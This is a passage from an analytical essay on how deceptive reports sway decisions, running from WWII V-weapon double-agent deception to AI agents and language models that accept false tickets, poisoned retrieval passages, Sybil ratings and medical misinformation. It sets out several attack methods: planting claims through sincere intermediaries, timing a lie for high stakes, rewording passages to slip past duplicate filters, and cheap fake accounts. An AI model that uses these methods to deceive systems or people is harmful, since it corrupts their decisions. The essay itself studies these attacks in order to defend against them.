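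The model also covers a crew whose aim is off from the start. If the bombs are falling 5 km short and the reports overstate their range by 5 km, the reported error is zero and the crew never adjusts its aim. With honest reports, it would have corrected the error within a few rounds. This case is closer to the situation in June 1944, when the V-1s were already falling short.

Suppose the crew also has an accurate sensor, and gives it a weight *w* between 0 and 1, leaving 1 − *w* for the reports. Its combined estimate of the error is *we* + (1 − *w*)(*e* + *b*) = *e* + (1 − *w*)*b*, so the true error settles at −(1 − *w*)*b*. If the sensor gets a fifth of the weight, the bombs end up 4 km short, and if it gets half, 2.5 km short. Averaging a good source with a bad one therefore reduces the error but does not remove it. The crew would do better to ask why the two sources disagree. The gap between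 them stays at 5 km however the crew adjusts its aim, which suggests that at least one of them has a constant bias.

The Germans had a sensor of this kind. Some V-1s carried radio transmitters, which let the Germans estimate where those bombs had landed. MI5 did not know about the transmitters at the time. The radio data indicated that the bombs were tending to fall short, while the agents claimed they were going too far. Jones later described a captured German map showing both sets of positions. Someone had written on it that the agents were particularly reliable, so there must be something wrong with the radio method, which amounts to setting *w* to zero in the model.

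The note was plausible, since the radio equipment could have been faulty. Masterman offers a less flattering explanation for German mistakes in general, which is that some officers could not judge an agent's work honestly because the agent brought them money, prestige or a comfortable post in a neutral country. It is unknown whether this applied to whoever wrote on the map. Meanwhile, the British were reading German messages, so they could find out which reports the Germans believed and adjust the next ones.

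Something similar could happen to an AI system even if the people reporting to it are sincere. A company's AI agent might decide how much evidence of a break-in it needs before isolating a machine, and raise this threshold whenever engineers tell it an alarm was false. An adversary posing as a supplier could convince the engineers that routine maintenance had caused several genuine alarms. The engineers would mark those alarms as false in good faith, and the agent would gradually learn to ignore the intruder. The company's network logs would play the role of the radio transmitters, and the outcome would depend on whether anyone trusted the logs over the engineers.

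### Did the weapons fall somewhere else?

At the time, British intelligence became increasingly sure that the deception was working. In its report to Churchill for January 1945, MI5 said there was "some reason to believe" that messages from Rover and another agent, Tate, were affecting where the missiles fell. A month later it concluded "with some certainty" that the agents had shifted the V-2s' average point of impact to the north-east of London. Masterman wrote that between 20 January and 17 February this point moved east by about two miles a week and ended well outside the London region. The V-2s came mainly from the Netherlands, so a rocket that fell short would land east of its target.

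MI5's authorised historian, Christopher Andrew, has suggested that without the deception another 1,300 people would have died and 10,000 more would have been injured. Masterman claimed a share in saving "many thousands of lives". His claim rests on a scientific expert's calculation of how many more people would have died if the average point of impact had been five miles further west each week. The expert knew nothing about the deception and assumed that the Germans had miscalculated. The calculation therefore estimates how many lives were saved because the rockets fell where they did, but it does not show that the agents' reports were the reason they fell there.

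The first of two later studies of where the weapons landed was Evans and Delaney's *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, published in 2018. Of the 10,386 V-1s that Germany launched against Britain, 2,420 hit the London region, and about half of those fell within 12.5 km of Tower Bridge, the presumed target. For bombs launched from France, the average point of impact was in Dulwich, 5.6 km south of the bridge. Evans and Delaney concluded that the deception did not significantly alter this pattern. An error of 5.6 km is less than 4% of the distance flown, within the guidance system's specifications, and German missile officers said after the war that they had not changed their aiming points.

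This is good evidence that the agents did not divert the V-1s from the target. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that they kept the Germans from correcting an existing error, which was the main thing they had permission to do. The Cabinet had at first rejected the plan because it did not want direct responsibility for where the bombs fell. When approval came in mid-August 1944, two months into the attack, the agents were told to confirm the Germans' belief that there was "no need to lengthen" the range. If they succeeded, the aim would have stayed the same.

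Evans and Delaney calculate that the inner London boroughs north of the Thames had about 1.5 times the population density of those to the south, so bombs that flew a few kilometres further would probably have killed more people. But crediting the agents with preventing this requires knowing that the Germans would otherwise have lengthened the range. The transmitter data gave them a reason to, and the note on the map suggests that their trust in the agents kept them from doing so. Nobody has shown that the batteries would have acted on the data if they had believed it. Evans and Delaney describe the British government documents on the subject as ambiguous.

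The second study, *Double cross*, tested the V-2 claim with the locations and dates of 1,115 strikes. A simple average of the locations would be misleading because the Germans also fired rockets at other places, such as Norwich, about 180 km away. The researchers instead used a method that police use to search for serial offenders. It sorts the strikes into clusters and estimates the centre of each one, without needing to know the number of targets in advance. They assigned 679 strikes to a London cluster centred in the east of the city, about 10 km from Tower Bridge. The fitted spread implies that 39% of the rockets would land within 10 km of the centre, 87% within 20 km and 99% within 30 km.

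The researchers then tracked the average impact positions through the campaign in overlapping 14-day periods. The average of all strikes moved considerably east, but largely because it included rockets that had fallen far from London. The centre of the London cluster did not clearly move east, and the claimed shift of two miles a week was no greater than random shifts in other directions at other times. They concluded that the Germans were "almost certainly deceived" as the British intended, but that the deception had little or no effect on where the rockets fell.

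They attribute this largely to the rockets' inaccuracy, which is only partly convincing. If a crew shortens its range by 5 km, the average impact moves by 5 km however widely the rockets scatter, although the scatter makes the change harder to see. With about 23 rockets a week in the London cluster, chance alone would typically move the weekly average around 3 km (roughly two miles) east or west. One such shift is not evidence of a change, but four in a row in the same direction would be harder to dismiss. The absence of a steady drift in the London cluster is therefore stronger evidence than the scatter.

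The method could also have missed part of a real shift. The researchers recorded no centre for any period in which the nearest cluster was more than 10 km from Tower Bridge, and another measure left out strikes beyond the London boundary. If the average moved well outside London, as Masterman said, these rules would have removed some of the evidence.

According to the study, the deception might have worked from the first rocket to the last, which would fit a cluster centred so far east of the target, but this is unlikely, partly because Masterman dated the effect to January and February 1945. A guidance fault would explain the same pattern. Walter Dornberger, who led the development of the V-2, also testified that most intelligence arrived too late to help correct the aim. The wartime claim looks unproven and probably overstated, although a smaller effect remains possible.

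### Changing a belief and changing an outcome

The evidence that the Germans believed the agents is strong. Besides the note about the transmitters, the British captured a map on which the Germans had used two weeks of agents' reports to place the average impact near Charing Cross, in central London, as the British wanted them to think. But the reports could change where the rockets fell only if someone adjusted the settings because of them, and in time. If Dornberger was right about the delays, *g* was close to zero, and the true error would have stayed the same no matter how large the lie was.

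Another deception from 1945 had a much clearer effect. German submarines had begun using the Schnorkel, a tube that let them recharge their batteries underwater, and could again lie in wait near the British coast. Minefields deep enough for ships to pass over safely would have stopped them, but Britain was short of mines and minelaying ships. Tate therefore told the Germans about many minefields that did not exist, saying he had heard about them from a friend on a minelaying ship. The crew of a submarine in the general area then reported, without giving their exact position, that mine damage had forced them to sink it. The Germans took the loss as confirmation of Tate's report and closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their own submarines.

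Here the Germans only had to give an order that their submarines could follow reliably. Even so, Masterman says the exact benefit cannot be assessed, because nobody knows how many ships the submarines would have sunk in that area.

AI systems that can act are often closer to the minefield case than to the rockets. If the agent in the server case believes the ticket, it can shut down the exact server the caller intended, perhaps within seconds. A system that adjusts itself from user feedback might act on false reports many times a day, without the delays that Dornberger described. The poor results against the V-2 therefore give little reason to expect false reports to AI systems to be harmless, but they are a reason to measure belief and action separately when testing such systems. A model may accept a false report and do nothing because it lacks authority or needs a colleague's approval.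 It may also say that it doubts the report but take the action anyway as a precaution.

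## How much agreement and a good record should count

An AI system that cannot observe an event can still check whether other people report the same thing and whether the person reporting it has usually been right. Both checks work well against ordinary mistakes but less well against an adversary, who may be able to deceive several people at once or wait until a trusted person's word matters most.

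### What a second report adds

In the server case, suppose that before any ticket arrives there is a 1% chance that attackers control the server. Each support engineer has an 80% chance of filing a ticket about it if they do, and a 1% chance of filing one by mistake if they don't. A ticket is therefore 80 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and this figure is the report's *likelihood ratio*. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its starting odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

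The odds start at 1 to 99. One ticket raises them to 80 to 99, a probability of about 45%. If a second engineer files a ticket, and the two make mistakes independently, the odds become 6,400 to 99, a probability of about 98.5%. An agent that waits for two tickets before shutting anything down looks quite safe.

Now suppose that, when the claim is false, there is a 0.5% chance that an adversary has planted it with every engineer, so that all of them file tickets. The tickets then have a *shared origin*, meaning that they look separate but trace back to one source. With *n* engineers, the probability that all of them file a ticket is:

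- 0.8ⁿ if the claim is true
- 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01ⁿ if the claim is false

In the second formula, 0.005 is the chance of a planted falsehood, and the rest is the chance that every engineer makes the same mistake by coincidence.

| Engineers, all filing tickets | Probability of a real attack if mistakes are independent | Probability with a 0.5% chance of planting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 56% |
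| 3 | 99.98% | 51% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 40% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 18% |

The third ticket lowers the figure because it does almost nothing to rule out planting. With two engineers, the chance of two false tickets is about 0.0051, and planting accounts for 0.005 of that. A third engineer makes a coincidence less likely, but this reduces the chance that all the tickets are false by only about 2%. Meanwhile, the chance that everyone would notice a real attack falls by 20%, because honest people sometimes miss things. When ten engineers out of ten agree, a plant is the better explanation.

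More tickets cannot solve this. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the tickets if the claim is true divided by their probability if it is false. The first is at most 1 and the second is at least 0.005, the chance of planting, so the ratio is at most 1/0.005, or 200. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, this limits the probability that the claim is true to about 67%. If the engineers never missed a real attack, more tickets would raise the probability towards 67% instead of lowering it, but never above 67%. For the agent to reach 95%, the chance of planting would have to be below about 1 in 1,900.

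The 0.5% is only an illustration. The real figure would depend on how easily an adversary could reach all the engineers and what the adversary would gain from it. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a plant reaches everyone. If three of five engineers filed tickets and two stayed silent, the probability of a real attack under the model would be 99.5%, because a plant would have produced five tickets. An adversary who knew this would leave two engineers out. More generally, the ceiling on the likelihood ratio for any pattern of reports is 1 divided by the chance that a deception would produce that pattern.

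Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues calculated the same effect for police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). They took error rates from experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then added a small chance that a flaw in the line-up, such as a conspicuous suspect, would lead 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If the chance of guilt started at 50% and 1% of line-ups had such a flaw, the chance of guilt could not reach 95%, however many witnesses agreed. Even with one flawed line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in ancient Jewish law that a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant if all of them found him guilty.

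These failures are accidents, and accidents are no more common when a conviction matters more. Someone who plants reports will do it when they stand to gain from it, so the chance of planting may be highest for the claims that would lead to drastic action.

### Information the adversary does not control

*Jones's lemma*, another of the rules of thumb that the CIA's research office collected, is named after R. V. Jones, the physicist who worked on the V-1 deception. Under this rule, deception becomes harder as the target gets more channels of information, but within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the lie. Extra channels therefore protect the target only if the deceiver doesn't control all of them.

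Suppose the agent can also search the server's own logs, which the caller cannot alter. The logs show signs of a break-in 80% of the time if there is one and 5% of the time if there isn't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. That is much weaker evidence than a ticket appears to be. But one ticket and a positive log search together give a break-in probability of about 90%, whereas three tickets alone give 51%. If three engineers file tickets and the logs show nothing, the probability drops to 18%. These figures hold only if the causes of false alarms in the logs are unrelated to the tickets. If the caller's story rests on a real but harmless fault that also shows up in the logs, the logs are no longer an independent check.

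The German officers trusted their agents and discarded the evidence from the V-1's radio transmitters. A majority vote would have led them to the same mistake, since they had several agents and only one radio method.

Language models do not consistently account for reports sharing an origin. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a test in which models judged claims about invented people, supported by up to ten reports from invented outlets. Two locally run models accepted far more lies when the number of reports rose from one to three, though acceptance did not keep rising steadily after that. A note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no difference to these two models, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it into account. Gemini Flash, a lighter model, already had an acceptance rate of 0.93 with a single report, so copies could raise it only slightly.

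*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, more encouragingly, that most models heavily discount exact repetitions. The results may differ because copies under the names of different outlets look more like separate reports. The same study found that an unauthenticated statement about where evidence came from changed how much weight models gave the evidence. An adversary may therefore be able to make copies count for more by falsely attributing them to different sources.

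In the wire-story test, the researchers supplied the information about origin, but three tickets from engineers who had all spoken to the same caller would come with no such note. Asking each engineer for their source might reveal the caller, but going back one step is not always enough. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, includes cases in which two chains of citations look independent but lead to the same origin two pages further back.

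Adding more AI reviewers does not replace tracing a report to its source. In an experiment described in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or another model judged with access to the original material. Models also make some of the same mistakes without reading the same feed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models used as judges, and finds that accounting for shared errors reversed the statistical conclusion in up to 28% of comparisons. By a standard formula for averaging, ten judges with that correlation provide about as much evidence as three and a half independent ones.

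### Medians, votes and reputation scores

Systems that collect many reports often combine them in ways that limit the damage from a few bad ones. Suppose seven spotters estimate the distance to a drone that is 10 km away. Five say 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11 km, and two fooled by a decoy say 40 km. The mean is almost 19 km, but the median is 11 km. As long as fewer than half the reports are wrong, the median stays within the range of the good ones. But if the decoy fools four of the seven spotters, the median is 40 km.

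A majority vote between two answers has the same limit. The result depends on how many reports are wrong, whatever the reason, so the honesty of the four spotters doesn't help. An adversary would have to bribe or impersonate spotters one at a time, but a decoy can fool everyone within earshot at once, with no more effort than fooling one person.

Reputation scores are meant to do better by giving more weight to people who are usually right. But a system that cannot observe the truth usually has to judge this by how often people agree with each other. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is a well-studied example. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The core of the algorithm models each rating as

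rating ≈ *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

where *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is, and *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. To be published, a note normally needs an *i*ₙ above 0.40. If only one political camp likes a note, the matching viewpoints account for its good ratings and *i*ₙ stays low. A note therefore needs support from people who usually disagree, which is harder to fake than a simple majority.

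Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters of 20,000 notes. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful, the system published only unhelpful notes. These raters did not need to coordinate. The algorithm's filter removes people whose ratings often differ from the consensus, and it worked well while bad raters were few. Above about 12%, they shifted the consensus enough to get past the filter. The exact threshold comes from one simulated population and may not hold for the real one. But any reputation score that relies on agreement has this weakness, because people who share a mistake make each other look reliable.

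Paying for agreement has a similar drawback. Because nobody can check the truth directly, some reward schemes pay people more when their reports help predict other people's. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that such a scheme can reward copying.

### Fake identities

If accounts are easy to create, one adversary can pose as a crowd. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied how it could work against X's Community Notes. X infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so an adversary can build up accounts that appear to disagree and then have them all support the same note. Using real ratings up to January 2025, they estimated that fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold for publication. The figure fell to 1.0% for the bottom quarter and zero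 for notes that raters had clearly rejected.

They put the cost of promoting one note at about $30.50. Ten accounts would each need a phone number at about $3 a month, and the ratings would cost 50 cents. The estimate covers only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly vote together, so reusing the same accounts would be risky. X, where several of the researchers work, responded to the study by asking selected contributors to rate notes and blocking a note if their ratings give it a very different score. If X sampled 1% of contributors, an adversary would need about 100 times as many accounts to be sure of having enough in the sample. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X has also tightened its rating thresholds and, since late 2025, has used a second scoring model to publish notes with fewer ratings.

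In both studies of Community Notes, the bad raters acted deliberately. A crowd of deceived people would be harder to deal with. They would pass an identity check like the one for Ukraine's spotters, and random sampling wouldn't help much either, because if 60% of users believe a false story, about 60% of a random sample will too.

A filter could instead look for reports that resemble each other. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested this on systems that look up documents before answering a question. For each of about 3,000 questions, they planted six passages supporting the same false answer in different words. Filters for near-identical wording caught all the plain copies, but the reworded passages could evade them. A filter that compared meanings could catch the remaining 14.2%, but only by flagging legitimate passages nine times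 as often. Honest reports of one event also resemble each other, so a strict filter would discard real corroboration.

The planted passages did harm even when the models did not repeat the false answer. In 47% to 66% of responses under attack, the models either refused to answer or gave an answer that was neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. That may be enough for an adversary who only wants to delay action on a real emergency.

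An honest majority also offers less protection than it seems to if few of its members report on the claim in question. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack on models that learn from users' ratings of their answers. In a test with false headlines, such as one announcing a 9% fall in the stock market, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. The study suggests that this happens because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and so doesn't cancel them. The attack poisons training data and doesn't involve a false report about a current event. But a ticket queue could have the same problem, since 500 honest tickets about printers are no evidence against three false ones about a server.

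### What a good record shows

A record of true reports is good evidence of honesty only if a dishonest source would probably have lied by now. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed a decision-maker who depends on an informant without knowing whether the informant is a friend, who wants the decision to go well, or an enemy, who wants it to go badly. Reliable reports earn trust, so even an enemy has a reason to tell the truth for a while. The enemy lies once a single lie would gain it more than staying credible.

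Suppose the decision-maker starts out 90% sure that the informant is a friend, who always tells the truth. If an enemy would lie half the time, ten true reports in a row raise that probability to 99.99%. If an enemy would tell the truth all ten times to build trust, the probability stays at 90%. The difference comes entirely from what the decision-maker assumes about how enemies behave.

*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, a later paper by Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), models a sender, such as a health agency, that always wants the public to take precautions, even when the risk is low. When its reputation is middling, the sender sometimes tells the truth to protect its credibility. When its reputation is very high, it issues a false warning every time the risk is low, and the public still follows its advice. The public is acting rationally, because by then it is nearly certain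 that the sender is the mostly honest kind.

### Saving a deception for high stakes

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, looked at the same choice from the deceiver's side. Double agents, broken codes and secret weapons can all produce a surprise, but using one risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether the occasion is important enough. Axelrod illustrated this with a dice game in which the roll sets the stakes and waiting costs money. The best policy is to wait for a three or higher, which earns $8.25 on average, compared with $7 for always using the first roll and a $3 loss for waiting for a six.

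Axelrod infers that leaders may be too confident in their predictions about an opponent just when the stakes become large, because they have learned from ordinary occasions, when the opponent had no reason to reveal anything.

A simplified model shows how long an adversary might wait. Suppose a deception works only once. In each round the stakes are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the adversary sees them before deciding whether to use the deception. A gain in the next round is worth a fraction *δ* (the discount factor) of the same gain now. Let *V* be the value of having the deception available at the start of a round. Keeping it for the next round is worth *δV*, so the adversary should use it when the stakes exceed a threshold *t* = *δV*.

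With probability *t* the stakes are too low, and the adversary keeps something worth *t*. Otherwise, the adversary collects the stakes, which average (1 + *t*)/2. So:

*V* = *t*² + (1 − *t*)(1 + *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*²)/2

Substituting this into *t* = *δV* and solving gives:

*t* = (1 − √(1 − *δ*²))/*δ*

With a discount factor of 0.9, the adversary waits for stakes above about 0.63, which takes 2.7 rounds on average. At 0.99, the threshold is about 0.87 and the average wait is 7.6 rounds. A more patient adversary therefore builds a longer clean record and then does more damage. The system would learn almost nothing from low-stakes reports, because the adversary never lies in those rounds.

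A clean record would have to be very long to settle the matter. In the calculation about the tickets, the agent could reach 95% only if the chance of planting was below about 1 in 1,900. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the company would need about 5,600 occasions on which there was no break-in and nobody planted a report of one. Even that record would not be enough if an adversary was waiting for something important.

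A quiet period can also make the target easier to exploit. *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, a working draft by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), models a spy who may or may not be able to read a target's messages. The target would rather communicate honestly, because misleading messages have drawbacks, but sends some as a precaution. A spy who acts on the messages reveals that someone is reading them. In the model's equilibrium, a listening spy sometimes acts and sometimes pretends to know nothing. Each round without incident makes the target less suspicious and more honest, which makes the messages more valuable to the spy. Once suspicion falls low enough, the target stops sending misleading messages, and a spy who is still listening always acts.

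This model describes managing a secret source, not planting a false report, but checks on incoming reports could follow a similar pattern. Suppose a company phones suppliers to confirm every break-in they report, finds no false reports for a year, and then stops. An adversary who learns this has good reason to plant a false report then. If the company kept phoning about a random share of reports, the adversary would at least find it harder to choose when to act.

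### When the trusted reporter is sincere

In Sobel's model, the trusted source plans to deceive. In the server case, the deception is planned by the caller, who has no record that the agent can see, and passed on by an engineer who is sincere and has a good record. Nobody appears to have tested any of these models on AI systems that receive reports from deceived people, but the models suggest several ways that sincerity changes the problem.

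The engineer has already earned the agent's trust with accurate tickets about other things, so the caller only has to deceive the engineer once. If the caller can choose between engineers, the one with the best record is the most useful target. That engineer earned the record mostly when nobody was trying to deceive them, so it is weak evidence of how they cope with a skilled liar. A caller who first spends months giving the engineer accurate warnings is using the strategy Sobel describes, but on the engineer instead of the agent. The agent sees only that the engineer is still reliable.

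Discovery also harms the adversary less than it would with a double agent, who can't be used again once a lie is exposed. When the server turns out to be fine, the engineer can honestly say that it was a mistake, and colleagues will probably go on trusting them. The caller may remain unidentified and be able to try again. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the 1979 model to cover this. They call the chance that a resource survives being used its *stealth*, and the chance that it survives a period of waiting its *persistence*. The resources they study are ways of exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, including social engineering. In one of their examples, the stakes run from 1 to 6 and the persistence is 80%. Raising the stealth from 10% to 80% lowers the best threshold for using the resource from 3 to 1, which means using it at every opportunity.

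The simplified model gives a similar result if the deception has some chance of surviving each use. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold falls from 0.63 to about 0.52 if that chance is 50%, and to about 0.36 if it is 80%. So when the person in the middle is sincere, the system should expect more frequent deceptions over smaller matters as well as a single large one. Low persistence has a similar effect, because the caller has less reason to wait if the engineer might mention the caller to the real supplier at any time.

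Lowering the engineer's reputation score after a false ticket would do little to stop the caller, who could phone a different engineer. It would also give engineers a reason not to admit that someone had deceived them. The company would do better to keep a record for the caller, or for the phone number or supplier account behind the story, if the ticket names one. It could also score engineers separately for what they saw themselves and what they passed on, much as intelligence services grade a source's reliability separately from a report's credibility. An engineer who is right 99% of the time about servers they have examined may be no better than anyone else at recognising a deceptive caller.

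## How language models weigh false facts that people pass on

The calculations about tickets assumed that the agent had accurate figures for how reliable its engineers were and how likely someone was to plant a story. A language model reading a real ticket usually has neither. The weight it gives the ticket depends on its training and the wording of its input, and the practical way to measure that weight is to give the model false claims and see how it responds. Researchers have done this most often in medicine, with models from 2024 and 2025. Tests of the 2026 models have mostly used abstract puzzles.

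A model could avoid the mistake in the server case at several points. It might notice that the claim is implausible, perhaps because the company's own monitoring has raised no alarm. It might ask for evidence, such as where the engineer got the information. Or it might decline to shut down the server, whether or not it believes the claim. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might call a claim doubtful and act on it anyway, or accept it completely and still decline because the rules require a manager's approval. Most experiments measure only whether the model notices that a claim is implausible, or how far the claim shifts its answer.

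Nearly all of these studies also use text that researchers typed, and none of those described here put a deceived person between the liar and the model. Their results still apply to some extent, because the model receives only text, and a sincere engineer's ticket could be identical to one a researcher invented. But a real engineer might add a hedge such as "the supplier says" and could answer questions about the phone call, while the typed cases rarely allow for either.

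### Why models accept what they read

Developers train language models to help the person who gives them a task, which normally means accepting that person's premises. An engineer who asks why a server is slow doesn't want to have to prove that it is slow first.

Models can go along with a false claim even when they have the knowledge to reject it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, gave five models requests that made no medical sense. In one, the user asked for a message advising people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol because Tylenol had new side effects, although Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. The models could match the two names when asked directly, but some complied with every such request. When prompted to recall the relevant facts first and given permission to refuse, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases.

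A model is easier to deceive when it has no relevant knowledge to recall, which is often the case. In the test with invented news outlets in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, three copies of a report persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept a lie about an invented person 76% of the time, but a lie that contradicted an established fact only 16% of the time. The engineer's ticket is more like the lie about an invented person, since nothing a model learned in training bears on whether attackers control a particular server this morning.

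Some of this apparent gullibility arose because the models had to choose between true and false. With a single report, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the lies about invented people. When the researchers also allowed "unsure" as an answer, it accepted 11% and answered "unsure" for the rest, which is about as well as anyone could do with one unverified report. But even with "unsure" available, acceptance rose to 59% with three identical copies of the report and 100% with three reports in different words. Three engineers who had spoken to the same caller would naturally describe the call in different words.

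Researchers also suspect that models are more likely to accept a false claim if it is written in a professional style. A hospital note or a well-organised incident report resembles the most reliable text in a model's training data. The main evidence comes from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and is less clear than the headlines about it suggest.

### Invented details in clinical cases

In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would notice invented medical details. They wrote 300 short clinical cases, each with one fabricated detail, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They ran every case through six models under three settings, which gave 5,400 outputs. They counted an output as an error if it repeated or elaborated on the fabrication as though it were real. For example, one chatbot described the invented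 "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition that causes fever, neck stiffness and headaches, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*.

In the first setting, the models received an ordinary prompt. In the second, the prompt warned that the information might be inaccurate. The third turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, which made no significant difference. The warning helped a good deal, but more for some models than others. GPT-4o made the fewest errors with the ordinary prompt, while a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) made errors in more than 80% of cases.

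The group then tried the method on a newer model, GPT-5, which did worse than GPT-4o with the ordinary prompt but much better with a warning (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*).

| Model | Errors with an ordinary prompt | Errors with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models in the first study | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 could evidently detect most of the fabrications but usually didn't flag them unless the prompt gave a reason to check. A newer model therefore won't necessarily flag more false claims, and the prompt can matter more than the model. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5, so these percentages are a poor guide to current error rates.

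A warning would probably also help less in the server case. A model familiar with the medical literature can detect an invented disease from the text alone, because the name appears nowhere in that literature. The caller's story about the server contains no such clue, so a warning might make the agent suspicious of every ticket without helping it identify the false one. Error rates on fabricated cases can't show this problem, because they don't count how often a warned model wrongly questions something genuine.

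### Hospital notes and social media posts

Much the same team published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. It covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the research. (Mount Sinai's own announcement mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.)

The false claims came in three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes into which two physicians had inserted one false recommendation, 140 health myths from social media, and short simulated cases that physicians wrote or validated. The basic prompt was an instruction to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, so a model failed only if it missed an error it had been told to look for. An AI that is only summarising a patient's chart is not told to look for errors.

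The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. They accepted almost 47% of those in hospital notes but only 9% of those from Reddit, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that AI systems "can treat confident medical language as true by default".

The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. The Reddit myths included putting garlic in the rectum, which doctors probably reject many times in the models' training data. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the example of a discharge note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. That advice is also wrong, but it sounds ordinary and few people have debunked it. The models also accepted few of the false claims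 in the physicians' simulated cases, even though these were clinical texts too. A better test would put the same false recommendation in a discharge note and in a Reddit post.

The researchers kept the claim fixed and varied the framing by rewording each prompt around one of ten logical fallacies. In the version that appealed to authority, the user claimed to be a senior clinician, endorsed the false recommendation, and asked whether it was correct. This framing made the models more likely to accept the recommendation. Of the study's prompts, this one comes closest to a false report passed on by an intermediary, since a trusted professional who sincerely believed the recommendation could write the same message. The result is also a concern for AI systems in hospitals, where most users really are clinicians.

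An appeal to popularity had the opposite effect, lowering acceptance to about one in eight, even though several reports can easily persuade a model. This may be because "everyone believes this" is a single assertion that many texts on reasoning list as a fallacy, whereas three separate reports look like evidence.

Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o was the least susceptible, and models specially trained for medicine did worse than general ones, according to a commentary republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. A clinic that runs a small medical model on its own computers to protect patients' privacy may therefore be using one of the more easily misled systems.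 One model appeared almost immune only because it did not answer in the required format.

### Stated reliability

An AI system that knows how often a source is right should adjust how much it relies on that source. Results on whether systems do this are mixed, even for quite simple cases.

In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), models estimated the probability of a statement before and after receiving one new piece of information. For instance, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang presented the new information either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that". The study tested 15 configurations (each a model run in a particular way), with models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

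The new information moved the models' estimates by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. The wording "someone said" reduced that movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations; the exceptions were an open model from OpenAI and a small Qwen model. So most models treat hearsay as weaker, and a tipster's "I heard from a friend" can affect an AI's judgement if nobody removes it. It is unknown whether the reduction is large enough, because the test items have no correct probabilities. The hearsay wording also made several models more likely to move their estimates in the wrong direction, which is a sign of confusion rather than sensible caution.

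Language models can badly misjudge a source's answer even when told how often the source is right. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test of Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice exam questions. The prompt gave a predictor's answer and stated how often the predictor was right. On four-option questions, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its answer should make no difference. If a predictor that is never right answers D, then D must be wrong. Yet both models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer in both cases. They also moved further when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. Apparently, seeing an answer made the models favour it, and the stated accuracy didn't cancel that effect. In an earlier study, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), a model's confidence likewise failed to reflect that its evidence was unreliable.

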